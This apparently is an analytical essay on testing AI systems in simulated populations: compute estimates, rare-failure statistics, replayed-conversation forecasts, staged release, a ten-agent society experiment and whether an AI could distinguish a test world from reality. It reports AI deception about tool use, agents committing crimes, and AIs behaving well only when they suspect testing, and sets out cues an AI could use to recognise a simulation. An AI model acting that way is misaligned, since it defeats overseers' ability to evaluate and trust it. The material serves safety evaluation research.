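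Suppose the developer has 10^22 FLOP/s, about a tenth of the world's present stock, and its computing power triples every year. Simulating eight billion people at 10^13 FLOP/s each takes 8 × 10^22 FLOP/s, eight times what the developer has. Two years of tripling would multiply its computing power by nine, so the wait is just under two years. At 10^15 FLOP/s per person, the developer needs 800 times what it has, and the wait is about six years. At 10^18, it needs 800,000 times what it has, and the wait is about 12 years.

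Because growth compounds, even very large errors in these inputs change the answer by years rather than centuries. With threefold annual growth, each tenfold increase in the computing power required adds 2.1 years to the gap. Carlsmith's plausible range for matching a brain, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, therefore leaves the gap uncertain by about eight years. Simulating only the United States rather than the world shortens the gap by three years. Simulating the town of 20,000 requires no wait at 10^15 FLOP/s per person.

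The length of the gap is sensitive to the growth factor because the factor applies in every year of the wait. The table gives the gap for eight billion people, again starting from 10^22 FLOP/s.

| Yearly growth | 10^13 FLOP/s per person | 10^15 FLOP/s per person | 10^18 FLOP/s per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 5 years | 16 years | 34 years |
| 2.5 times | 2 years | 7 years | 15 years |
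| 3 times | 2 years | 6 years | 12 years |
| 5 times | 1 year | 4 years | 8 years |

The row for 2.5 is probably closest to current hardware growth. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, the total stock will eventually grow at the same rate. The higher average of 3.3 since 2022 includes a surge in 2023 that has not recurred.

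Better software can raise the growth factor. If computing power grows 2.5 times a year and the computing needed for each simulated person halves each year, the effective factor is five. Something similar is already happening with language models. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Developers who need only language-model personas can probably benefit from most of that improvement. It is unclear whether it would help with functional equivalents of people, since nobody has built one.

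### How much computing a tester could claim

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that five American companies own more than 70% of the world's AI computing power, and that Google alone owns about a quarter. But a company that owns chips doesn't necessarily have them free for a test. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) notes that much of Google's computing power is unavailable to Google DeepMind, because Google rents it to other companies or uses it elsewhere in the business.

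OpenAI had about 8% of the world's total at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* puts the share of OpenAI's computing that went to running models earlier that year, rather than to training and experiments, at around 44%. A company that gave all the computing it uses to run models to a simulation for a year would have to turn its customers away. One percent of the world's total, or about an eighth of what OpenAI had, seems more realistic. A frightened government might requisition much more.

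If the share is fixed, hardware growth determines when simulating a population becomes feasible. Each year of delay in human-level AI then shortens the gap by a year, until it reaches zero. This ignores any effect the AI has on hardware or software.

In the next table, a tester has 1% of the world's computing power, and human-level AI arrives on the early, middle or late date. Under "steady", computing power grows by a factor of 2.5 each year throughout. Under "slowing", the factor falls to 1.4 after the end of 2030. The 1.4 comes from *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 LessWrong post that estimates how many copies of the first human-level AI could run at once. In its projections, made with Epoch AI's code, the largest feasible training run grows fourfold each year until 2029. Electricity then becomes the limit, and the yearly growth factor averages about 1.4 in the 2030s.

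| FLOP/s per person | Growth | Eight billion people affordable in | Gap if AI arrives at the end of 2027 | Gap if AI arrives in October 2032 | Gap if AI arrives in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Steady | 2031 | 4 years | None | None |
| 10^13 | Slowing | 2033 | 5 years | Under 1 year | None |
| 10^15 | Steady | 2036 | 9 years | 4 years | None |
| 10^15 | Slowing | 2046 | 19 years | 14 years | None |
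| 10^18 | Steady | 2044 | 16 years | 12 years | None |
| 10^18 | Slowing | 2067 | 39 years | 35 years | 17 years |

If human-level AI arrives at the end of 2027, a simulation of the whole world is still years away in every row. If it arrives in 2050, computing power is an obstacle only to brain emulation, and only if growth has slowed. A tester with 10% of the world's computing power rather than 1% would wait about two and a half years less if growth is steady, and up to seven years less if it slows.

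### The computers that trained it

The usual reason to expect a short gap is that training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky argued that whoever creates the first human-level AI could use the computing power that trained it to run several hundred million copies for a year. He was worried about what the copies might do to humanity, but a developer might also hope to populate a simulated world with them.

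Karnofsky assumed that human-level AI would arrive around 2036, taking 10^30 operations to train and 10^14 FLOP/s to run. Then

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

which is about 300 million years. That is one copy for 300 million years, or 300 million copies for one year. If the training had taken only 100 days, the same machines could run about 1.2 billion copies at once. At 2.5-fold growth, the developer would reach eight billion in about two years. Karnofsky adds that the copies could earn money to rent more hardware, or find ways to run more copies on the hardware they had. Either would shorten the wait.

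This argument is much weaker if human-level AI arrives early. *Counting AGIs* projected that the largest training run in 2026 would use roughly 10^27 operations, a thousandth of Karnofsky's figure. Spread over 100 days, that is 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP/s, enough for 1.1 million minds at 10^14 FLOP/s each or 110,000 at 10^15. If a run of that size produced human-level AI, the computers that trained it could simulate the population of a city but not of a country. The developer would probably own other computers too, but even all of OpenAI's computers at the end of 2025 could have simulated only about three million people at 10^15 FLOP/s each.

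*Counting AGIs* also collects other people's estimates. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, calculated that the chips used to train GPT-4 could run about 300,000 copies of it, each producing ten words a second. He expected the number to grow tenfold with each of the next two generations. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, suggested that the first human-level AI could amount to perhaps 100 million human equivalents. Amodei wrote that the computing clusters of about 2027 could run millions of copies, working at 10 to 100 times human speed.

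These numbers depend on what counts as one person's worth of thinking. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's models were processing around 19 trillion tokens a day in 2025, and converted this into workers in two ways. If a person thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours, that is about 240,000 tokens a day, and OpenAI could match 80 million workers. But GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a software task that would take a person an hour. By that measure, OpenAI could match between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Combining the two, Epoch AI estimated seven million "digital workers", with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

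Dividing OpenAI's computing by 10^15 FLOP/s per brain gave only about 100,000 people. Epoch AI's higher figure of seven million workers could still be right, because a language model may do a clerk's work with much less computing than the clerk's brain uses. But Epoch AI counted only work that AI could already do, and only for eight hours a day. A simulation would also have to cover the clerk's life outside work, including how she decides whether to trust an AI that has taken over the council. If simulated people think equally hard for 16 waking hours, the computing for seven million workers would support only 3.5 million of them.

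### When thinking is expensive

Karnofsky's argument also assumes that running a human-level AI takes little compute. The first one might reach human level only by reasoning at length about each task. *Counting AGIs* accounts for this by considering how much a model achieves per token. If the AI needs a thousand tokens for every one a person would use, the number of copies falls by a factor of a thousand. At 2.5-fold growth a year, that adds seven and a half years to the gap.

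OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, is a precedent for this. It cost around $3,000 per task in its most expensive setting. At that price, a town of 20,000 people who each performed one such task a day would cost $60 million a day to simulate.

Such prices have not lasted, however. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by a factor of about 13 each year since 2023, measured on five benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill. After three years at that rate, a $3,000 task would cost about $1.40, and the town would cost $27,000 a day. This is a strong reason to doubt that the cost of heavy reasoning would keep the gap open for long. But all five benchmarks measure skill, and none measures the cost of reproducing human behaviour such as holding a grudge.

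Townspeople also don't need to think hard about most of what they do. If 1% of a shopkeeper's decisions take a thousand times the normal amount of computing, the average computing per decision rises elevenfold, which adds about two and a half years to the gap rather than seven and a half. But those hard decisions may be what the test is about. A developer would want her to think properly about whether to sign over her shop, even if they saved money by having her think only briefly about lunch.

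### An able mind and an accurate copy

The largest reductions in the computing needed may help with running human-level AI but not with simulating human populations. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes estimates that 10^14 FLOP/s is more than enough to run an AI as good at inventing science and technology as the mathematician John von Neumann. He gives a 75% chance that a single high-end gaming computer of January 2023 could run such an AI at human speed, after a few years of software improvements.

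The median forecast on Metaculus at the time was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, also for several years after the first demonstration. The forecasters used a lower standard for human-level AI than Byrnes did, so the disagreement is wider than the difference between the two figures. In the gap formula, that difference amounts to almost nine years at 2.5-fold growth.

Part of Byrnes's reasoning is that a programmer who understands how the brain learns can write the same method directly for a computer chip, without simulating neurons. He compares this to multiplying numbers on a laptop, which can either multiply them directly or simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator that is multiplying them. Both give the right answer, but the simulation takes orders of magnitude longer. Byrnes lowers his estimate by perhaps a factor of 100 for this, which he says he does without justification.

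If Byrnes is right, running eight billion able minds would take 8 × 10^23 FLOP/s, only about eight times the world's present computing capacity. But those minds would not represent the actual human population. A developer who wants to know whether an AI could swindle the public learns little from a simulation in which everyone is as able as John von Neumann. A programmer who builds minds without simulating neurons may also leave out the mistakes and moods that a population test depends on.

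Byrnes gives another example of how much extra computing power accuracy can require. The Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. In the 1990s, 25-megahertz computers could imitate it well enough to play its games. A programmer who later wanted a perfect imitation struggled to make it run at normal speed on a 3-gigahertz computer, with 120 times the clock speed of those earlier computers. If simulating people accurately takes 120 times as much computing power as simulating them adequately, the developer has to wait about five more years for the accurate simulation.

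The rough imitations generally needed corrections for particular games. A developer could likewise correct a simulated population, for instance by making personas less agreeable after noticing that they agree too readily. But unlike players, who knew which games they wanted to play, developers don't know what a new AI will try. They therefore cannot correct every error in advance, and the AI may exploit one that remains.

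### Why the gap might not close

Growth in computing has already slowed. The capacity added worldwide each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and might reflect only a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Money could be the next limit. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year. If each dollar buys 40% more computing every year, spending would have to grow 1.8-fold a year to keep computing growing 2.5-fold a year. After four years it would pass $10 trillion, nearly a tenth of what the world now produces annually. Economies made much richer by human-level AI might be able to afford that, but investors may not be able to if AI is still well short of human level by then.

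More chips don't help if nobody has the right data. An AI interviewer could in principle question every American at once, so interviewing each person for two hours, or 640 million hours in total, might take only a few weeks. Persuading everyone to take part would be harder. The interviews would also have the same weakness as those researchers have tried, which helped predict people's survey answers but not their choices when money was at stake.

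To predict how people act over time, developers probably need long-term records of behaviour, which take as long to collect as the period they cover. For example, five years of evidence on how people live with human-level AI can't exist until five years after human-level AI does. If a test needs this evidence, the gap is at least five years, however many chips the developer has. Computing power and software also have to be ready, but the developer can work on them while collecting the data, so the gap is the longest of the three waits rather than their sum.

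The gap could even be permanent for some tests. People will change as they get used to AI. They may become more trusting, or much less so after a scandal. If it takes three years to gather and use the data, the simulation always represents people as they were three years ago. That may be good enough for testing how an AI would manage traffic, but it is a poor basis for predicting what a society will accept from an AI if that society's opinion of AI changes every year.

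### If superhuman AI arrives first

A gap of nine years matters much less if AI stays at human level for 20 years than if it stays there for one. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* describes a common view in San Francisco of how AI could quickly pass that level. A company builds an AI that matches its best AI researchers and runs millions of copies. It uses their discoveries to train a better generation, which makes further discoveries. The magazine cites one estimate of only four years between AI that can do 20% of human tasks and AI that can do all of them.

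If superhuman AI follows human-level AI by two years, most of the gaps in the table are too long for the test to be ready before superhuman AI arrives. The same chips could run either simulated townspeople or AI systems that do research, and a company racing its competitors has reason to choose the research.

But those researchers could also speed up the simulation. Suppose the AI arrives at the end of 2027, the tester has 1% of the world's computing, and each simulated person requires 10^15 FLOP/s. With steady growth in hardware and no progress in software, the gap is nine years. If AI researchers also cut the computing needed per person tenfold every year, the number of people the tester can simulate grows by a factor of 25 a year instead of 2.5, and the gap shrinks to two and a half years. The simulation then has some chance of arriving in time. However, it would depend on software written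 by the new AIs, which would be closely related to the AI under test. The developer would have to check that they hadn't designed the simulated world so that the AI would pass.

In 2023, Saad published six reasons not to be confident that superintelligent AI will make large research simulations obsolete before anyone runs them. As of late 2026, some of these reasons look much stronger than others.

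One possibility is that the first human-level AIs will be brain emulations or cerebral organoids (small pieces of brain tissue grown in a laboratory), with superintelligence still decades away. Saad already thought this had become less plausible. It is even less plausible now, because the largest brain anyone has completely mapped is a fly's, and forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

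Safety concerns may also stop people from ever building superintelligence. This is somewhat easier to imagine than it was in 2023 because there is support among AI companies for a voluntary slowdown, but stopping would be a much bigger step than slowing down.

The reason most relevant to safety testing is that developers' own demand for simulated tests could make large simulations arrive sooner. In the gap formula, this demand would increase the share of the world's chips used for simulation, and going from 1% to 10% saves two and a half years at steady growth. The demand could also fund data collection. But the tests developers run with simulated users today are far smaller, so most of this demand has yet to appear.

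Saad argues that even a superintelligent system would need simulations to approximate what it cannot calculate. The argument still holds, because it hardly depends on the state of AI. But it gives us reason to expect large simulations after superintelligence arrives, and those would come too late to test the first such system before its release.

AI might also become superhuman only in narrow fields where exact long-term predictions are possible, leaving simulations as the best way to forecast everything else. Recent progress gives this some support, since AIs do best at software tasks whose results are easy to check. An AI could plausibly be far better than any human programmer and still be mediocre at predicting a revolution. Such an AI might still be dangerous, since it could break into a power station's computers without being able to predict how voters would react.

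The last reason is that superintelligence may be expensive or scarce at first, so cheaper simulations would remain worth running. But AI prices are falling, and if they fall 13-fold each year, a system that costs a thousand times too much becomes affordable in less than three years. Scarcity could last longer if the system's owners or a government restricted access for reasons other than cost.

Saad's reasons concern research simulations in general, but a safety test differs from most of them. A government that wanted to know how its people would cope with a nuclear winter could ask a superintelligent AI and might never need to run the simulation. But it can't find out whether that AI is safe just by asking it. Safety tests would therefore still be needed after superhuman AI arrives. A simulation that is ready too late to test the first superhuman AI could still be useful for testing later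 ones, provided that people can still decide which AIs to release.

AI might also stay near human level for some years, leaving time for the simulation to catch up. *Counting AGIs* describes several ways this could happen. If AI research hits a plateau, or companies hold back because of their own safety commitments, chip factories can keep working and the gap closes at its normal rate. A government pause on training new models could have the same effect if it allowed simulations to continue. The post also mentions a war between China and Taiwan, which could halt both AI progress and the supply of advanced chips. Computing power would then stop growing, and the formula would give no finite wait, because the growth factor would be one.

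## Can a test work without a whole population?

An AI that serves a hundred million people deals with most of them one at a time. A developer who can't simulate a society can simulate these individual interactions, such as those with a customer or a patient, and check how the AI behaves in each. If it behaves well in a large enough sample, it probably behaves well in general, much as a pollster can predict how a nation will vote without asking everybody.

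### Three million clean conversations

The size of the sample depends on how rare a failure the developer wants to rule out. If the AI misbehaves in a fraction p of its conversations, the chance that n independent conversations all go well is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n conversations without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. Getting the rate below one in a million therefore takes about three million conversations.

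Computing power is no obstacle to a test of this size. If each conversation has 5,000 tokens, simulating the users with a 100-billion-parameter model takes about 3 × 10^21 operations. A single H100 chip could do that in two and a half weeks at its theoretical peak speed.

A single failure raises the number of conversations needed to about 4.7 million. If the checker misses half of all failures, the developer needs six million conversations in which none is found.

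The conversations have to be independent, which is harder to arrange in a small town. Three million conversations is 150 for each of the 20,000 residents. But if the AI's failures depend on whom it is talking to, 150 conversations with the same shopkeeper may provide little more evidence than one. The test then has an effective sample of 20,000, and the developer can conclude only that fewer than one person in 6,700 triggers a failure.

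The sampled conversations also have to represent the people the AI will meet and what it will be able to do. If none of them gives the AI a chance to take over a central bank, three million good results don't show what it would do if it had one. The AI must also behave as it would outside the test, which it may not do if it recognises that it is being tested.

Even when all this holds, a failure rate of one in a million may be too high. At that rate, an AI that has 100 million conversations a day would fail about 100 times a day. That might be tolerable if the failures are rude replies, but not if they are working recipes for a pathogen.

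Some harms also need an unusual person. Suppose an AI is dangerous only in the hands of one person in a million, perhaps a laboratory technician with access to a virus and a grudge against his city. The chance that a town of 10,000 contains at least one such person is

1 − (1 − 10^-6)^10,000 ≈ 1%

The other 99% of towns have no such person, so the harm cannot happen there, however long the test runs. The real world has about 8,000 such people. If the harm requires two different kinds of one-in-a-million people to find each other, the chance that a town has both falls to about one in 10,000. In the real world, they might meet online within a week.

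A developer who thinks of the technician can write him into the test. Red-teamers, people who deliberately try to make an AI misbehave, do roughly this when they play dangerous users. Inventing one technician takes far less work than simulating a million people to get him by chance, which is a good reason not to wait for a bigger population, although this method covers only the dangerous people somebody has imagined.

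### Harms that no single conversation contains

Suppose a depositor asks an AI whether her bank is safe. The AI answers, correctly, that it is slightly riskier than the bank across the road, and she moves her savings. If ten million depositors get the same advice on the same morning, the bank collapses. Even three million tests with one depositor each would miss this problem, because there is nothing wrong with any single conversation.

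To see the bank run, the developer needs depositors who share a bank. A town of 20,000 might be enough, so an effect that arises from people interacting doesn't always require a huge population. But sometimes population size alone changes the result.

Measles is a well-understood example. People who catch it become immune, so in the long run the disease depends on newborn children. In a simulated town of 20,000 with 240 births a year, there can be only about nine new cases a fortnight on average. Measles comes in waves, and between waves the town's cases soon fall to zero and stay there until a visitor brings the disease back. In a simulated city of five million with the same birth rate and the same rules, the average is about 2,300 cases a fortnight, and the disease can survive the quiet periods. Real towns and cities differed in the same way before vaccination.

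A rumour that an AI starts could behave similarly. It might die out in the town once everyone has heard it, but keep reaching new listeners in a nation. A developer who saw only the town would conclude that such rumours die out on their own.

One remedy is to measure individual reactions in a small, lifelike test and then put the measurements into a large, crude population, as the billion-agent opinion experiment did with a language model's answers. This works badly near a tipping point. If each person who believes a rumour convinces R others on average, and R is below one, a single believer eventually produces

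1 / (1 − R)

believers, including the first. At R = 0.9 that is ten people, and at R = 0.99 it is 100. Above one, the rumour can spread until it runs out of people to convince. So an error of a little over 10% in measuring how persuadable people are can turn a rumour that reaches ten people into one that reaches a country. Current personas have much larger errors than that. In the interview study, the simulated effects of five experiments were typically almost five times the real ones.

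The rule of three is also much harder to satisfy when the failure affects a whole society, as a bank run or a coup does. Each run of the simulation then counts as one trial, however many people or conversations it includes. A developer who wants 95% confidence that the AI ruins fewer than one society in a hundred needs 300 runs without such a failure.

### Replaying real conversations

Developers already have a very large number of conversations with real users in the records of their existing products. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how to test a new model with them. The company takes a real conversation with an older model, deletes the model's last reply, and has the new model write that reply. Another model then checks the new reply for misbehaviour. The user's half of the conversation is completely realistic because a real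 user wrote it.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried this on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the released model's rates of misbehaviour, then compared the two.

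The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, the forecast might be 15 or about 7. When the frequency of a kind of forbidden content changed at least 1.5-fold from one model to the next, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts, got seven right. But across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming nothing would change.

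The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of this error to differences between the test's software and the real product's. Even with real users, the test could not be accurate unless it also reproduced the AI's surroundings.

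An AI's surroundings are harder to reproduce when it acts as well as talks. An AI that edits files may use hundreds of tools in one task, and running an untested model on live systems could cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict. OpenAI therefore has another language model simulate the tools' responses. For about 120,000 coding tasks that its own employees had given to an AI, it also gave this model the original record, a copy of the code from that time, and examples of past tool responses. With these aids, a judge that saw a real and a simulated version picked the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without them, the figure was 11.6%.

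Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran a similar simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra got about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. The comparison helps show which model is safer, but it cannot rule out rare disasters, because even 54,000 tasks with no flags would show only that the rate is probably below one in 18,000. OpenAI notes in the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

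OpenAI says the rarest behaviour its method can be expected to measure is one that occurs in one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues add that a million replayed conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million. Developers could find more rare failures by replaying more conversations or by choosing those where failures are more likely. In a separate analysis, OpenAI found that conversations in which the user's mood got worse were about twice as likely to contain breaches of its rules for model behaviour. Selecting such conversations finds more failures for the same effort, but the developer then has to correct for that selection when estimating how common failures are.

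The sample is also incomplete. Williams and colleagues left out people who had not allowed their data to be used to improve models, as well as business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. These exclusions mostly protect privacy, but someone planning a crime has reason to use a temporary chat, so the missing conversations may include some of the most important ones.

Outside researchers normally can't see private conversations, so OpenAI tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations whose users agreed to publication in exchange for free access to older models. With 100,000 of these conversations for each of three new models, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent private data. An independent tester could accept the larger error when studying common failures.

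The people in a replay cannot react, which is its greatest weakness as a substitute for a population. If the new model tells a user to move her savings, the test ends before anyone can see whether she does it or tells her neighbours. Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement in early trials with longer simulated conversations. But their method only measures how often a reply is bad, and the replies in the bank run are all good.

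The recorded users were also talking to an older model. This mattered little between successive versions of GPT-5. Williams and colleagues estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold if the software had matched perfectly. They warn against assuming the same after a big jump in capability, because people may ask a superhuman AI for things they wouldn't think to ask of GPT-5, such as help winning a war.

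### Letting a few people use it first

A developer can see how real people react to an AI by releasing it to some of them. According to the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, Anthropic decided against releasing the model generally because its capabilities had increased so much, and instead gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to partners while testing continued, and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* describes a policy of starting conservatively and adjusting after experience with real use. For Astra, OpenAI added a period of restricted use among its own staff, with a monitoring system that can call in a human to stop the AI's work.

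Anthropic's experience shows why developers want this stage. Before letting its staff use Mythos Preview in tools that let it act, the company spent 24 hours testing the model's alignment, running about a dozen investigations in parallel. *Section 4a*, an online digest of the system card, reports that these tests found no sign of coherent misaligned goals but missed the most concerning behaviours. Those appeared only later, during monitored use by staff.

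Staged release still requires a large sample to reveal rare failures. If an AI fails once in a million conversations, a trial of 100,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of showing no failures. Continuing at 100,000 a day for a month gives the three million conversations needed under the rule of three, but about three real failures can be expected along the way. A developer might accept that risk if the failures are badly wrong tax returns, but not if they are engineered pandemics.

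The early users are rarely typical, either. Security specialists and AI company staff know a lot about AI and presumably distrust it more than most people do. A trial among 10,000 of them has the same 1% chance as the small town of including a one-in-a-million person, or probably less if the company has vetted them.

More importantly, the AI's effect on society grows with each stage of release, so effects that need scale appear last. Ten thousand depositors cannot bring down a national bank, so the developer would see a bank run only after releasing the AI to millions of people, when the test is already taking place in the real economy. Staged release is still the best available source of evidence about effects that build slowly and can be reversed, such as patients gradually making fewer appointments. But it is a poor way to find out whether an AI would seize power once it could, because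 the developer would learn this only at a stage when the AI could do it.

### Ten agents to a world

Small simulated societies let people and AIs react to each other without real harm. In 2026, the startup Emergence AI ran several for 15 days, far longer than Smallville's two. Its paper *EMERGENCE WORLD* describes five worlds with ten AI agents each. Every world had the same roles, including a scientist, an engineer and a conflict mediator, and the same rules against theft, violence, arson and deception. The agents had more than 120 tools, including ones for punching, intimidating and setting fires, so they could break the rules. They had to earn energy to stay alive, and they could vote on proposals at a town hall.

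Four worlds each used one company's model for every agent, and the fifth used a mixture.

| Model behind the agents | Crimes recorded | What happened to the ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | All survived |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | Crime was still rising at the end |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | Their world ended after about four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | All died within seven days |
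| Mixture | 352 | Seven died, after which crime levelled off |

These totals can mislead. Grok's agents committed far fewer crimes than Gemini's, but over only about four days, and both worlds had about 46 crimes a day. GPT-5-mini's low total is weak evidence of good behaviour, because all its agents died. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*, says these agents forgot to prioritise their own survival.

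Claude's world was peaceful, but its agents cast 98% of their 332 votes in favour of proposals. Emergence AI thinks they may have been rubber-stamping them. If these agents were meant to represent human voters, they would be too agreeable, a flaw that makes personas easy to manipulate.

Emergence AI reports that Claude's agents did commit crimes in the mixed world, where they took up intimidation and theft. A developer who had tested Claude only among copies of itself would have missed this. The result suggests that which other agents are in a simulation can matter as much as how many there are. Outside simulations, an AI will increasingly have to deal with other companies' AIs.

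The experiment doesn't show why the agents changed. They may have copied their neighbours, as Emergence AI suggests, or defended themselves, or faced a worse shortage of energy in that world. The company ran each world several times and says the broad pattern was the same, but the published numbers come from one run of each, and it does not claim that the models caused the differences. The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini are small, cheap versions of their makers' models. Soon after publication, the commentator aigovernancelead noted in *Emergence World* that the experiment had not been independently audited.

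The experiment also doesn't show what a larger society would do. Emergence AI thinks its worlds tended either to coordinate well or to collapse suddenly, and warns that human supervisors might be too slow to step in. This pattern may be common to AI societies, or it may result from having only ten agents. If three of them die, the society loses 30% of its population and possibly its only engineer, whereas three deaths would have little effect on how a town of 20,000 runs. The company plans to vary the population size in future, which would help distinguish these explanations.

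None of the agents represented a particular human or a typical one. The experiment is therefore a test of how AIs behave, and its crime figures can't be used to predict how human crime would change if one of these models ran a city.

### If the simulated people can suffer

Even a developer who could eventually simulate a whole population might have a moral reason not to. If the simulated people are conscious, a test in which the AI starves a city would cause real suffering.

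Saad thinks large simulations with conscious minds are about 60% likely to become feasible, provided that nothing halts technological progress in the next century. If they do, he gives about a 40% chance that people will run them on a large scale without believing that the minds inside are conscious. The chance of both is therefore roughly 24%. The chance of harm is lower, since some of those minds might lead good lives. These are one philosopher's estimates, and he stresses that no theory of consciousness is generally accepted.

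He also thinks simulated tests can be ethically better than real ones. They can keep dangers away from the outside world, spare participants suffering, or make it possible to get their consent. In medicine, researchers could infect unconscious simulated patients with a disease instead of human volunteers. The same reasoning supports testing a potentially fraudulent AI on simulated pensioners before real ones, as long as the simulated pensioners feel nothing.

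Saad mentions another acceptable kind of participant, one who is conscious but has only pleasant experiences. Such participants might be suitable for testing a medicine, but rarely for testing an AI's effect on a society. The developer wants to know how people respond when the AI makes them poor or afraid, and participants who cannot be unhappy would not respond as real people do.

The moral risk tends to rise with how closely a simulation reproduces people. Saad thinks it unclear whether current machine-learning systems are the right sort of thing to be conscious, which makes personas relatively safe. Brain emulations would work much more like human brains, so there would be more reason to think they can suffer. They might also be the best subjects for testing whether an AI could terrorise a population.

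Repeating the test makes the problem larger. If 20,000 people lived for ten years in each run, the 300 clean runs needed to bound a society's risk of ruin at one in a hundred would add up to 60 million years of simulated life. A developer could reduce the suffering by stopping each run as soon as something terrible began, but then the test would not show whether the town recovers, and ending the run might itself wrong the people in it. A replayed conversation creates no new people to suffer, and a conversation with one simulated user creates at most one. These smaller tests therefore have a moral advantage as well as a practical one wherever they can answer the developer's question.

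## Could an AI tell a simulated world from the real one?

Until the gap closes, any world testers can run will be smaller and plainer than the real one. A tester with 1% of today's AI computing power could run about a million functional equivalents at 10^15 FLOP/s each, or one for every 8,000 people alive. The rest of the population would have to be simulated more crudely or left out. An AI that has read about a world of eight billion people might notice that most of the people it meets can hold only simple conversations.

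An AI that notices it is in a simulation may behave well only until the test is over. If a developer wants to keep the AI in doubt, the AI must still be unsure once it is in the real world. An AI could fail to recognise a simulation and still recognise reality, just as people usually take a dream for real while dreaming but have little doubt that they are awake afterwards.

### Why reality might be hard to mistake

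*If Anyone Builds It*, the online supplement to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that a smart enough AI would recognise reality with great confidence. Its starting point is that reality differs from anything testers could build.

One difference is that the real world contains what produced the AI. A language model exists because people wrote a huge amount of text, other people built factories that make chips, and a company used the chips to train a model on the text. Those people exist because physics allowed a species like ours to evolve. A simulated village has no chip factories and too few people to have written the text. A tester can add a history book that mentions the factories to the village library, but an AI that was free to travel would expect to find a factory.

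Reality also has far more computing power than it takes to run the AI, while most simulated environments are much smaller than the AI inside them. Because simulated computers have to run on the tester's real ones, a tester with 1% of the world's chips could give the AI at most 1% of the computing power it would find in reality, even if none went to simulating people. Slowing the simulation down gets around this limit, since the AI's thinking slows down with it, but results may then take far too long.

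People's reactions to a superhuman AI would be another clue. Suppose such an AI makes a brilliant trade on the stock market, and people make a billion trades in response over the next day. If Anyone Builds It concedes that testers could easily fake a billion stupid trades, but considers it implausibly hard to fake a billion that show human intelligence. The computing power required is less of an obstacle than this suggests. If each trade takes a minute of thought at 10^15 FLOP/s, the total is

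10^9 × 60 × 10^15 = 6 × 10^25 operations

which Colossus 2 could, on paper, perform in about six hours. The testers could also pause the AI while they waited. What they lack is software that reacts as people would, so this part of the argument is strong for as long as the gap lasts and weaker once somebody can run functional equivalents by the million. Even then, the testers would have no record of how real traders respond to a superhuman trade. The AI wouldn't have one either, though it might be better at guessing.

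The remaining difference is in the rules. In reality, rivers and traders both follow from fairly simple laws of physics. A game such as *Minecraft* has many arbitrary rules about blocks and tools, and an AI inside it looks like something somebody added. An AI might notice this without knowing what a computer is. It is hard to say how much weight the AI would give this, since people don't agree on why the laws of physics are simple.

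All of this assumes that the AI looks for such differences and reasons well about them, which is fair for a superhuman AI but not necessarily for today's. The AI must also know what to expect of reality. Language models learn this from text, so one in a simulated town could work out what is missing without having seen a real one. It might still wonder whether our own universe has makers, but *If Anyone Builds It* argues that a series of small simulations beforehand would do little to raise that worry.

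### What a tester can leave out

A tester needs to fake only what the AI observes, as in the simulations Bostrom describes, which generate detail on demand. An AI fixing a billing program sees some files, a few messages from colleagues and the results of its own commands. None of these depends on whether the simulated world contains a chip factory in Taiwan, so the size of that world hardly matters for a short task like this.

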